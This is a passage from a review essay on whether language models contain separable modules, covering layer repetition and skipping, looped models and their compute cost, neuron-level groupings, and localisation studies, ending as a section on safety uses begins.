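Westerhoff and colleagues tested how much each edit matters by taking paths that correct a wrong answer with at least two edits and undoing one edit at a time. The correction failed in 45 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The difficulty of the question made little difference. These figures may be too low, because they include only shortened paths that the search had tried, and the search tends to build on paths that already work.

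About half of the edits are indispensable to a correction, and each path works for a different, scattered set of questions, so it is hard to predict what any one edit will do. We would expect corrections to be this fragile if a particular combination of disturbances happened to push the model to the right answer. If the edited blocks were modules, each edit would have a predictable effect, though some questions might still need two edits.

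The search's success rate also varied with the type of mistake the model had originally made. Westerhoff and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each wrong answer was related to the right one, for example by being close in value or having the wrong sign. The search corrected 63.7% of related answers and 40.6% of unrelated ones. From this they infer that most paths make a small adjustment to an answer that the model had nearly reached. But the labels are loose, since 88% of the wrong answers counted as related, and near misses may be more common on easier questions. Small adjustments also don't explain the corrections of unrelated answers, though with 200 attempts some of those could be lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

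The clearest evidence of luck comes from multiple-choice questions. Westerhoff and colleagues took 6,866 MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in its standard layer order but right on a path found by the search, and shuffled the answer options. The accuracy of those paths fell from 94.2% to 17.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The standard order scored about 42% on the full test both before and after the shuffle. It lost 30% of its right answers and gained about as many new ones, but this is far too little change to explain the drop in the paths' accuracy.

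Some of the paths simply made the model favor one answer letter. Skipping layers 20 to 23 made Qwen3-8B choose option C on 76% of the questions, and skipping layers 28 to 31 made it choose A on 74%. A router trained on MMLU-Pro proposed the same five paths for every question, and at least one of them gave the right answer 62.5% of the time. Replacing the four altered paths with the fixed answers A, B, C and D gave 62.8%, so the apparent success of the paths here requires no reasoning.

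Mathematics problems have no option letters to favour, so this doesn't prove that the paths found for them are equally meaningless, and their small advantage over sampling suggests they aren't. But except in Qwen3-32B, where the gains came from answering before the token limit, no single edit solved clearly more mathematics questions than the standard order. A reusable module should clearly beat the standard order on at least some recognisable type of question.

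The paths fit the weaker claim about regions better. The 25 most successful paths for Qwen3-8B at the second-easiest level edit many different blocks, but they tend to avoid the layers around 6 and 25, which were also the model's edges in the sweep of repeated and skipped blocks. In all six models, the shortest working paths almost never skip the earliest layers. The searches therefore point to similar places where a model tolerates changes, but they give little evidence that the blocks between those edges have separate jobs.

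## Whether repeated layers repay their computing cost

Repeating a block increases the computation needed for every token the model processes. That extra computation could instead go toward longer answers, several attempts at each question or a larger model, so repetition may not be worthwhile even if it improves accuracy.

### What a repeat costs

A model's layers usually have the same dimensions, so each needs about the same amount of computation. If a model has N layers and runs m of them a second time, its cost per token grows by a factor of

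c = (N + m)/N = 1 + m/N

For Ng's repeat of seven layers out of 80, c = 87/80 = 1.0875.

Repeating a block of layers needs no extra memory for weights as long as the software runs the same stored layers twice. CalmeRys-78B, a descendant of Ng's 72-billion-parameter model, appears from its name to store a second copy of the repeated layers. Even with one copy, the processor must fetch the block's weights from memory and do its arithmetic a second time. When a model generates one token after another, most of the time goes to fetching weights.

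Repeating attention layers also takes more memory. Each attention layer caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. On a second pass, the layer receives a different hidden state and computes different keys and values, so the cache needs room for both sets. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the cache for a looped block therefore normally grows in proportion to the number of passes.

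Sukthanker and Cameron measured how repeating layers affects speed and memory use on a data-centre graphics processor, using loops that increased the number of layer runs by a quarter. Each token took 22 to 26% longer, the cache grew by 25 to 33%, and the processor produced about a fifth fewer tokens per second when serving many users.

### Two matched comparisons

Sukthanker and Cameron propose two tests for a loop. The equal-parameter test compares the looped model with its twin, a model trained on the same data for the same steps but without the loop:

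gain at equal parameters = accuracy of looped model − accuracy of twin

This test ignores the extra computation. If the loop passes, the equal-computation test compares it with the best use of an unlooped model that costs no more:

gain at equal computation = accuracy of looped model − best unlooped accuracy at the same cost or less

The computation needed for an answer is the total number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, multiplied by the computation per token. The unlooped model can run with several limits on answer length, and only its best result counts. Choosing that result on the test questions slightly favours the unlooped model.

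For a frozen model, the twin is the original. The training-free loop in Qwen3-8B did not clearly pass the first test, with gains of 2.0 points on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and 0.6 points on MATH-500, a set of harder problems (p = 0.74). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the loop had no effect. The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model and scored significantly higher on MATH-500, with 80.2% against the looped model's 76.6%. The two did not differ significantly on GSM8K.

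The gain on GSM8K may still be real. A more compute-intensive loop in the same model significantly improved GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but slowed the model by an estimated factor of 1.74. On MATH-500, looping added less than one point at 1.7 times the original running time, while sampling several answers and taking a majority vote added four to five points.

The loops in the next table were in place during fine-tuning, which turned Qwen3.5 base models into reasoning models. The short fine-tune used 100 million tokens of worked solutions, and the long one used 400 to 464 million. Scores are the average percentage of correct answers across five tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

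| Model | Fine-tune | Tests | Twin | Looped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 44.2 | 48.3 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Long | All five | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Long | All five | 67.6 | 66.3 | 0.16 |

Only the smallest model gained, and it did so in all four training runs. It also beat the best unlooped alternative at equal computation, 48.0% to 45.1%. A third recipe, which added reinforcement learning, produced no significant gain at 4B or 9B.

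Even the successful loop is useful only when memory is scarce. After the same short fine-tune, the unlooped 4B model scored 83% and took 29.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 25.3 milliseconds for the looped 0.8B model. But the 4B model stores five times as many parameters, which may be too many for a phone.

### Other causes of an apparent gain

Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, and the grading program marks unfinished answers wrong. If repeating layers helps a model finish, its score will rise even if its reasoning is no better. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, an altered path through the layers helped Qwen3-32B in much the same way.

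A decoding rule called budget forcing fixes much of this without extra compute. It ends the reasoning shortly before the limit (512 tokens here) so that the model always writes an answer. The next table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for the 0.8B model, over two training runs. Compute is relative to the twin without budget forcing.

| Version | Accuracy | GSM8K answers finished | Cost |
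|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 43.9% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Looped | 48.2% | 76% | 1.20 |
| Twin with budget forcing | 54.2% | 97% | 0.96 |
| Looped with budget forcing | 56.5% | 97% | 1.18 |

The free rule improves the twin's score more than twice as much as the loop does. When both models use the rule, the looped model still scores higher, so finishing more answers can't be the loop's only benefit. Across all four training runs, though, this remaining lead came only from GSM8K. When one run was checked with 1,024 tokens reserved for the answer instead of 512, the lead was no longer significant at the default limit.

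Extra training can also be mistaken for a benefit of looping. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, a frozen Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with a loop and 88.7% without it. After they trained both versions on 33 million tokens, the two were within one point of each other on every benchmark. The training had improved both, so anyone who compared the trained looped model with the original checkpoint would have credited the loop with the whole improvement. Unequal training can also hide a benefit of looping. An unlooped 0.8B twin overtook the looped model when it had three times the fine-tuning data, but when both had the extra data and used budget forcing, the looped model led by 64.1% to 60.1%.

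Perplexity can be a misleading way to choose a loop because some loops lower it only by making an overconfident model less certain. Raising the temperature has the same effect without a loop. The model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature, normally 1, before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the loop with the best perplexity lowered perplexity by 17.1%, while raising the temperature of the unaltered model lowered it by 27.4%. With each model at its own best temperature, the loop's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the original's, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.2%, compared with 68.2% for the original. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore rank loops by calibrated perplexity, a model's perplexity at its own best temperature, to avoid rewarding a flatter distribution. Loops chosen this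 way improved calibrated perplexity at every size from 1.7B to 32B, but clearly improved accuracy only at 8B.

### Whether the tests were too easy

The 4B and 9B models might have failed to gain on GSM8K because they already answered most questions correctly; the 4B model scored 90.0%. That explanation is not plausible for the harder tests. On the two years of AIME, the 4B model scored 49.3% and 41.1%, and the 9B model scored more than 12 points higher on each. The loop changed the 4B model's scores by half a point or less.

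Sukthanker and Cameron also estimate how much the loop would have to gain to justify its cost. They assume that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation per token. The 9B model uses about 2.25 times as much as the 4B model and scores 7.9 points higher on the five tests. A loop with a cost factor of 1.29 should therefore gain

(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points

The measured effect at 4B was zero, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.1 points, which rules out a gain of 2.5 points but not a gain of one. The interval does not include variation between training runs, and the long fine-tune of the 9B model was a single run. Comparison with the 9B model is a demanding standard, because that model also has more parameters in which to store facts, and a loop adds none. It is still the right standard for anyone who could run the larger model instead.

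The conclusion covers loops with a fixed number of passes, added with modest budgets and a few training recipes. Sukthanker and Cameron warn that other kinds of recurrence may behave differently. They cite work by You, Fu and colleagues (2026) in which fixed loops did worse than unlooped models that used the same amount of computation, but loops that varied the number of passes helped.

### Loops learned with large budgets

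Training with a loop for much longer gives better results than the short fine-tune of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The table compares that fine-tune with four longer projects, listing GSM8K accuracy for a comparison model without a loop and then for the looped model. The last column gives the looped model's approximate computation per token relative to the unlooped model, based on the number of layer runs or, for Ouro, parameter counts.

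| Looped model | Training tokens | Comparison model | Without loop | With loop | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.1 billion | Twin | 54.7 | 61.2 | 1.25 |
| Encode, Think, Decode, 1B | 50 billion | Twin | 44.1 | 56.6 | 2 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama, 1.1B before conversion | 52 billion | Original, trained on the same data | 45.2 | 51.2 | 12 |
| Huginn, 3.5B | 180 billion | Twin | 1.8 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
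| Ouro, 1.4B | 7.7 trillion | Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 78.9 | 1.4 |

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn with a loop from the start. The model has two opening layers, a block of four that runs repeatedly, and two closing layers. With 32 passes through the block, these eight layers make 132 layer runs. They compared Huginn with its twin at 180 billion training tokens, then continued training it to 795 billion. At that point it scored 34.8% on GSM8K with 32 passes and zero with one.

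Huginn easily outperforms a twin with the same number of parameters, but the twin ran the block only once per token and so used much less computation. Huginn needed almost as much computation per training token as a 32-billion-parameter model, yet on most general tests it scored about as well as the first version of OLMo-7B, which was trained on three times as much text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that, on GSM8K, Huginn was less accurate with extra passes and no written reasoning than when it wrote out its steps.

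In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Ouro models run their entire stack of layers four times. The 1.4B version scored 82.4% on MATH-500, against 59.6% for Qwen3 4B, but 67.4% on MMLU, against 73.2%. These comparisons call for caution because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more computation than one pass through 4 billion, and the two models had different training data. Similar caution applies to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), in which a further-trained Ouro 2.6B scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME and Qwen3-4B scored 3.3%. The paper describes this as trading computation for accuracy.

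In an experiment with matched computation, Zhu and colleagues also trained tiny models to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times scored 92.2%, while 12 separate layers scored 34.8%. In another experiment, looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits of factual information per parameter. A learned loop can thus be the better use of computation when a task applies a few rules many times, but it doesn't let the model store more facts.

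Converting an existing model into a looped one takes far less computation than training one from scratch. In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) repeated the last stage of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining with a loop over four of the model's 16 layers. Two passes through those layers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.1% to 51.1% with 1.25 times the computation, and five passes raised it to 56.6% with twice the computation. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. Accuracy on a harder mathematics benchmark peaked at 6.2% with three passes, and with five it was slightly below the 4.6% of the model without the loop.

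In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), McLeish, Li and colleagues object that the results of *Encode, Think, Decode* don't show whether the gain justifies the extra computation. They compared their own looped models with the originals they were converted from, at equal training computation. On mathematical text, the original models' accuracy levelled off while the looped models' accuracy kept rising. The table's result for TinyLlama comes from a separate run on mixed data and uses 32 passes through eight layers. That makes 264 layer runs per token, compared with 22 in the original model.

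### What training supplies

A model trained with a loop can adapt to the unfamiliar hidden states that repeating layers creates, but two attempts to train Huginn show that this is difficult. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens in a text became nearly identical because each pass mixed them further. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one.

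Geiping and colleagues solved these problems with extra rescaling inside each layer and a lower learning rate. Their design also feeds the output of the opening layers into the block on every pass, so that repeated updates don't overwhelm the information from the original text. Unlike a frozen model, theirs was trained with a random number of passes, so its closing layers learned to use the hidden state after few passes or many.

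Models trained with a fixed number of passes are less flexible about how many they can run. Ouro 1.4B, trained with four passes, scored 41.2% on MMLU after one pass, 67.5% after four and 64.5% after eight. On a set of olympiad problems, the 2.6B reasoning version's score fell from 76.4% after four passes to 39.3% after eight.

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, added only 6 million trained parameters to a frozen model with half a billion. The additions include a connection that feeds the early layers' output back in on later passes. With training on intermediate steps, the model learned to complete one step of a task per pass. Its accuracy stayed at 70% or better up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth it had trained on. The original weights could evidently support a reusable step, but only after the added parts had been trained to use it.

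A small amount of training isn't always enough, though. Sukthanker and Cameron tried to teach Qwen3.5-4B to use a second pass with 50 million tokens and a reward for making correct answers more likely. When they did this after the model had learned to reason, average accuracy was 51.0%, against 60.3% for the control. They also continued pretraining the 0.8B base model with a loop. It began to predict text better than its unlooped twin after about 0.5 billion tokens, but after 5 billion it still predicted text worse than a twin given the same training computation.

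These successes are only indirect evidence about modules in ordinary models, because training with a loop teaches the block to work on its own output. Location also matters less after training. In the frozen Qwen3-8B, repeating a seven-layer block ruined the model if the block began in the first seven layers and helped if it began at layers 8 to 16, which fits the edge that Westerhoff and colleagues found at layer 6. After both versions had trained on 33 million tokens, the chosen position was no longer clearly better than others on the three main benchmarks.

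### Model size and separable regions

Ng believes that larger models separate their stages more cleanly. If repeats help because of that separation, gains should grow with model size. Gains instead shrank with size in the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models and in Panuganti's less reliable results. Frozen models show no steady trend. The loops that Sukthanker and Cameron selected changed scores little at 1.7B and 14B and helped on some tests at 8B. At 32B they raised all six scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but the tests took 2.9 times as long.

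Ng could still be right about separation, because clear borders might make a repeat less harmful without making it useful. A small model might benefit simply because it has too few layers for the task. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, while the 4B and 9B models both have 32. Sukthanker and Cameron do not settle on a reason.

None of these tests used a model as large as Ng's, which has 72 billion parameters, and his repeated layers add much less computation than theirs. Under their logarithmic rule, 8.75% more computation should bring about a tenth of the gain from a model 2.25 times as large. Ng's average gain of 1.14 points would therefore justify the extra computation if a model 2.25 times as large scored less than about 11 points higher on the same leaderboard. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the rule holds for models the size of Ng's.

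Results from the Qwen3.5 family give some support to Ng's view. In the 4B and 9B base models, the layers that ranked best in the search by calibrated perplexity were eight at the very start of the stack, and repeating blocks that began at layers 13 to 20 made predictions worse. In the 27B model, Ng found his best blocks near the middle, but he ranked them by scores on his two probe tasks instead of perplexity. Running the same search with the same questions on all three models would show whether a reusable middle region appears as models grow.

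## Groups of neurons, heads and experts inside the layers

Experiments that skip, repeat or move whole layers can isolate a module only if it fills whole layers. A module could instead consist of a few hundred neurons in each of twenty layers, mixed with neurons that belong to other modules. Skipping any of those layers would then damage several modules. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found that formal, physical and social reasoning drew on the same mid-to-late layers, but mostly on different neurons within them.

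The architecture allows such groups because the feed-forward part of a layer is itself a sum. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write it as

FFN(x) = σ(w_1 · x) v_1 + σ(w_2 · x) v_2 + … + σ(w_n · x) v_n

Each term is one neuron. The weights w_i determine which inputs x the neuron responds to, the function σ turns the match into an activation, and the neuron adds the vector v_i in proportion to that activation. No neuron takes input from another in the same layer, so switching off a group does not change what the rest of the layer computes. Attention similarly divides into heads that each add their own vector.

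### A score for clustering

Network scientists often measure how well a network divides into groups with the modularity score Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004:

Q = sum over all groups c of [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number of links with both ends in group c, and d_c is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of links inside the group. The second is the share expected if link ends were paired at random.

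Suppose that A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one link joins C to D. The graph has seven links. Each triangle contains three of them and has seven link ends, so

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 0.36

Dividing the same graph into the pairs AB, CD and EF gives only 0.08, and putting all six nodes in one group gives 0.

A high Q doesn't mean that the groups have natural borders. If 100 nodes form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, and the ring is cut into ten arcs of ten nodes, then Q is 10 × [ 9/100 − (20/200)² ] = 0.80, more than twice the score of the triangles. But every node in the ring is connected in the same way, so moving all the cuts along by one node gives the same score. A model whose layers change role gradually could score highly for the same reason.

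Q also does not measure function. If the links represent weights, a cluster contains neurons that strongly affect one another. Links based on similar activity instead group neurons that respond to the same texts, and these neurons may do unrelated jobs that tend to arise together. Finding out what a group does requires disabling it and measuring which abilities decline.

### Communities of weight matrices

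Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for clusters in three versions of Llama 2. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes the attention queries in one layer. They used ChatGPT to label the mental skills that questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets require. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. From these data they built a network in which two matrices have a strong link if the same skills rely on both, and they divided it with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a grouping with a high Q.

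Each community of matrices had its own mix of skills, but clusters of the skills themselves didn't match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. Fine-tuning the community that matched a set of skills changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equally large random set of matrices did, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning every matrix gave the highest accuracy.

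Bhandari and colleagues compare these results with three kinds of nervous system. They consider language models most like the brains of birds and small mammals, which have specialised regions that depend heavily on one another. The other two are the human brain, which has specialised regions with a few connections between them, and the octopus nervous system, parts of which work largely on their own.

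The analogy relies on evidence about whole matrices, which is coarse. A single feed-forward matrix contains weights for every neuron in that part of the layer, so it could appear general-purpose even if its individual neurons were specialised. The fine-tuning test also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where the skill is already located.

### Neurons that respond together

Zhang and colleagues examined individual neurons in two Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer. T5 is dense, so all its neurons run for every token. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts that sends each token to one expert at a time. The researchers assembled 576 yes-or-no tests, of which 529 distinguish two senses of a word, 39 separate true facts from false ones, and eight come from language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each test, they measured how well each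 neuron's activation predicted the answer and marked the 1% of neurons in each layer that predicted it best.

They also sorted the neurons in each layer of T5 into 16 groups that tend to be active together. A group counted as functional if it contained significantly more of the neurons marked for one type of test than expected by chance. The table shows the percentage of groups that were functional.

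| Version of T5 | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Trained, groups of co-active neurons | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

The second row is a necessary control because even random groups often qualified for word senses. This happened because the same neurons rank highly on many of those tests, and a group needs only a few of these neurons to qualify. The evidence for real groups is much stronger for facts and language tasks, where grouping neurons that are active together made a large difference.

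Zhang and colleagues tested whether T5 relies on these groups. They divided each layer more finely, into 96 groups, and added random noise to the groups that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. When they added noise to more than 6% of the neurons, targeting whole groups harmed performance more than targeting the same number of individually selected neurons. They infer that neurons in a group work together.

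But accuracy also collapsed on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups. This shows that the groups matter for language tasks in general, and perhaps for nearly everything. Testing whether the damaged model could still recognise facts and word senses would have distinguished these two possibilities.

The groups form early in training. The ranking of groups on each test became mostly stable after about 15% of the training steps, and the ranking of individual neurons after about 75%. A neuron's group may therefore be a more stable description of its role than any measurement of the neuron alone.

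### Converting a dense model into experts

If neurons come in groups, a dense model should be able to run only the groups that a token needs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, turned this idea into a method for converting a trained model into a mixture of experts:

1. Divide the neurons of each feed-forward part into groups that tend to be active together.
2. Build a router that uses the hidden state to predict which groups matter for the current token.
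3. Run the highest-ranked groups and leave out the others.

Regrouping the neurons doesn't change the output, because it just reorders the terms of a sum. Only the third step changes it, by skipping small groups of neurons. This is similar to skipping a layer, but the skipped groups can differ for each token. Using 10 to 30% of the feed-forward weights preserved over 95% of the original performance on a range of tasks.

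MoEfication was designed for models that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for any negative input. Many neurons in these models add nothing for a given token, so leaving them out doesn't change the output. Most current models instead use gated units, in which one set of weights computes a gate that scales each neuron's output. The gate is rarely exactly zero.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, convert models with gated units, and they don't train even a router. They run five examples from each of 42 tasks through the model and record the gate of every neuron. They then calculate the neuron's coefficient of variation:

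CV = standard deviation of its activity across tasks / average activity

A neuron has a high CV if it responds to only a few tasks rather than about equally to all of them. The neurons with the highest average activity go into a shared group that always runs. This group contains 20 to 70% of a layer's neurons and is smaller in layers with more specialised neurons. The remaining neurons are grouped by their patterns of activity across tasks. The average gate weights of each of these groups serve as its router, so a group runs if the hidden state closely matches its average neuron.

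The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, with no further training. CMoE is a similar method from 2025, which Zhao and colleagues tested only on Llama 3. LLM-Pruner and FLAP remove the same parts for every token.

| Method | Share left out | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Most active neurons, chosen one by one | 50% | 68.2 | 72.9 |
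| ExpertWeaver | 25% | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| CMoE | 25% | 57.2 | not tested |
| LLM-Pruner | 25% | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FLAP | 25% | 45.8 | 58.7 |

Random guessing would score about 30 on these tests. ExpertWeaver preserved 71% of Llama 3's score above that level, and CMoE preserved 64%. The loss is substantial for a model that still runs three quarters of its feed-forward neurons. On MMLU alone, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 47.0%.

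Both methods did better than removing the same parts for every token, so different inputs need different neurons. But picking neurons one by one did far better still, even with twice as many left out. If the neurons formed clean modules, choosing whole groups should have worked almost as well. The comparison somewhat favors the one-by-one method, because it uses each neuron's actual gate, while the router must predict which group will be active. Choosing groups by their neurons' actual gates would show how much of the loss comes from the router and how much from the grouping.

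Zhao and colleagues also found that CV varies with depth. The early and late layers contain mostly neurons that are active in every task, while the middle layers contain many specialised ones. The long run of middle layers can therefore contain a good deal of finer structure, even though the layers look much alike as wholes.

### The language network

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localizer, a short experiment that compares brain activity during two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, then used a t-test to find the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one entry of the hidden state after a layer, so a 32-layer model with hidden states of 4,096 entries has 131,072 units.

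Disabling the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences severely impaired language in all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally completes the familiar sentence. With those units disabled, it produced "fox" and a string of "fool". Disabling random units usually left the continuation unchanged. Disabling only the most selective 0.125% of units still had a large effect on three language benchmarks (0.8 standard deviations), while disabling the same number of random units had almost none (0.1).

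The method was less successful for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for demanding-reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social-reasoning units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found specialised units for mathematical reasoning in three of ten models and for social reasoning in four.

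The comparison with random units shows that the language units are important, but not that they are important only for language. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no such separation in language models, because a model that can't process its input can't do any task presented in words. The same collapse could also happen if the language units include entries of the hidden state with unusually large values that the whole model depends on, whatever they represent. Comparing the language units with random units of similar typical size would test this.

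*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling the key neurons for verbs in Llama 3 changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. The effect is clear, but a double dissociation would also require that disabling the verb neurons leave nouns unaffected, and vice versa.

### Neurons and heads with several jobs

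One reason why abilities are hard to separate by disabling neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons or entries in its hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and has to represent three features. The model can assign them directions spread evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron detects a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. If only A is present, the detector for A gives 1, and the other two detectors give −0.5, which becomes 0. Two entries can therefore hold three features, as long as the features rarely occur together.

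Disabling a single entry cannot remove B alone. Disabling the first entry removes A and leaves B and C recognisable. Disabling the second turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), and the two detectors then give 0.25 for either feature, so the model can no longer tell them apart. Subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along B's direction does remove B, and leaves the signals for A and C at 0.75. Saha, Bergen and Khosla found the same difference between disabling neurons and removing directions in their small networks.

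Neurons in real models also serve more than one function. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some of the best neurons for recognising facts were also among the best for language tasks, and this overlap was more common than in an untrained model. The shared group in ExpertWeaver consists of neurons that are highly active on average, and many of them are highly active in every task.

Attention heads can also have several uses. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2023 that GPT-2 Medium uses much the same circuit for two seemingly unrelated tasks: working out which of two people received something, and naming the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Similarly, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units for several kinds of grammatical agreement.

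This kind of reuse is evidence that modules perform operations shared between tasks, rather than each task having its own module. If the same heads pick the right item out of a list in both of Merullo's tasks, the model can apply that operation to different material. Such heads are closer to reusable parts than anything Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found in the networks that learned addition twice. A search for modules organised by subject, such as mathematics or emotion, could miss them because they would appear in the results for every subject.

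### A workspace made of directions

If features correspond to directions, a functional part of a model may be a set of directions that no list of neurons or layers can describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a structure in Anthropic's Claude. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that most mental processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part enters a shared workspace, where a person can report it, reason with it and use it flexibly.

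Gurnee and colleagues find the corresponding part of the model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change that shows how a slight change in each input affects each output. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how activity inside the model affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that are ready to appear in the model's output, even if they never do. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space.

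Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies within a band of intermediate layers. Depth therefore still matters, but those layers also do other processing. Skipping or repeating one of them would alter both the J-space and that other processing.

The lens selects representations by their effect on the output, so we would expect the model to be able to report what they contain. The claim that they form a workspace therefore depends on their other properties, such as their use in deliberate reasoning. Even if the claim is right, a workspace is not a module in the sense used here, because it makes information available to many parts of the model, while a module should depend little on what happens inside other parts. In the theory, specialised processors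 exchange results through the workspace, but finding the workspace doesn't show that the processors exist.

### How separable the specialised groups are

Han and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether specialised groups are separable. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, comprising eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Every question has a twin that differs slightly and has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they calculated

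score_i = (z_i − z'_i) × g_i

where z_i and z'_i are the neuron's activations for the two versions, and g_i is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. They took the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that scored highest on one task, gave them the activations from the altered question, and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
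|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation among all four domains. The pattern was similar in all six models and when the neurons were disabled by other methods, such as setting them to zero. Vocabulary might instead explain the pattern, since questions about physics mention objects and questions about social life mention people. GPT-2 provides a partial check, because it can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

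The groups are loose, however. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Random selections of this size would share about 0.1% at most, so the domains are far from independent. Some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits or in words, and this raises the average damage within domains.

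The scoring formula also gives zero to any neuron that is equally active for both versions of a question, however necessary that neuron is. Neurons that represent the 86 or the plus sign in the example would score close to zero, because both versions contain those symbols. The method therefore finds neurons that help determine which answer is right but misses many that the model needs for both versions. This could explain why removing Han and colleagues' language neurons barely affected reasoning, while removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units left the models unable to do anything with words.

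Some of the neurons that decide an answer can thus be separated by ability, but not everything an ability requires can be. The abilities seem to share language processing and general-purpose neurons, and also to have separate parts that a researcher can damage selectively. Such damage does not show whether those parts can be reused. A direct test would be to copy one domain's neurons from a fine-tuned model into another model with the same ancestor, leave all the other neurons in those layers unchanged, and see whether only that domain improves.

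## Locating and removing capabilities for safety

A map of a model's functions would help with safety if it showed developers which layers to protect during fine-tuning, which neurons to delete to remove a dangerous skill, or which layer changes would stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tried all three uses, mostly on small models.

### Layers that tell harmful requests from harmless ones

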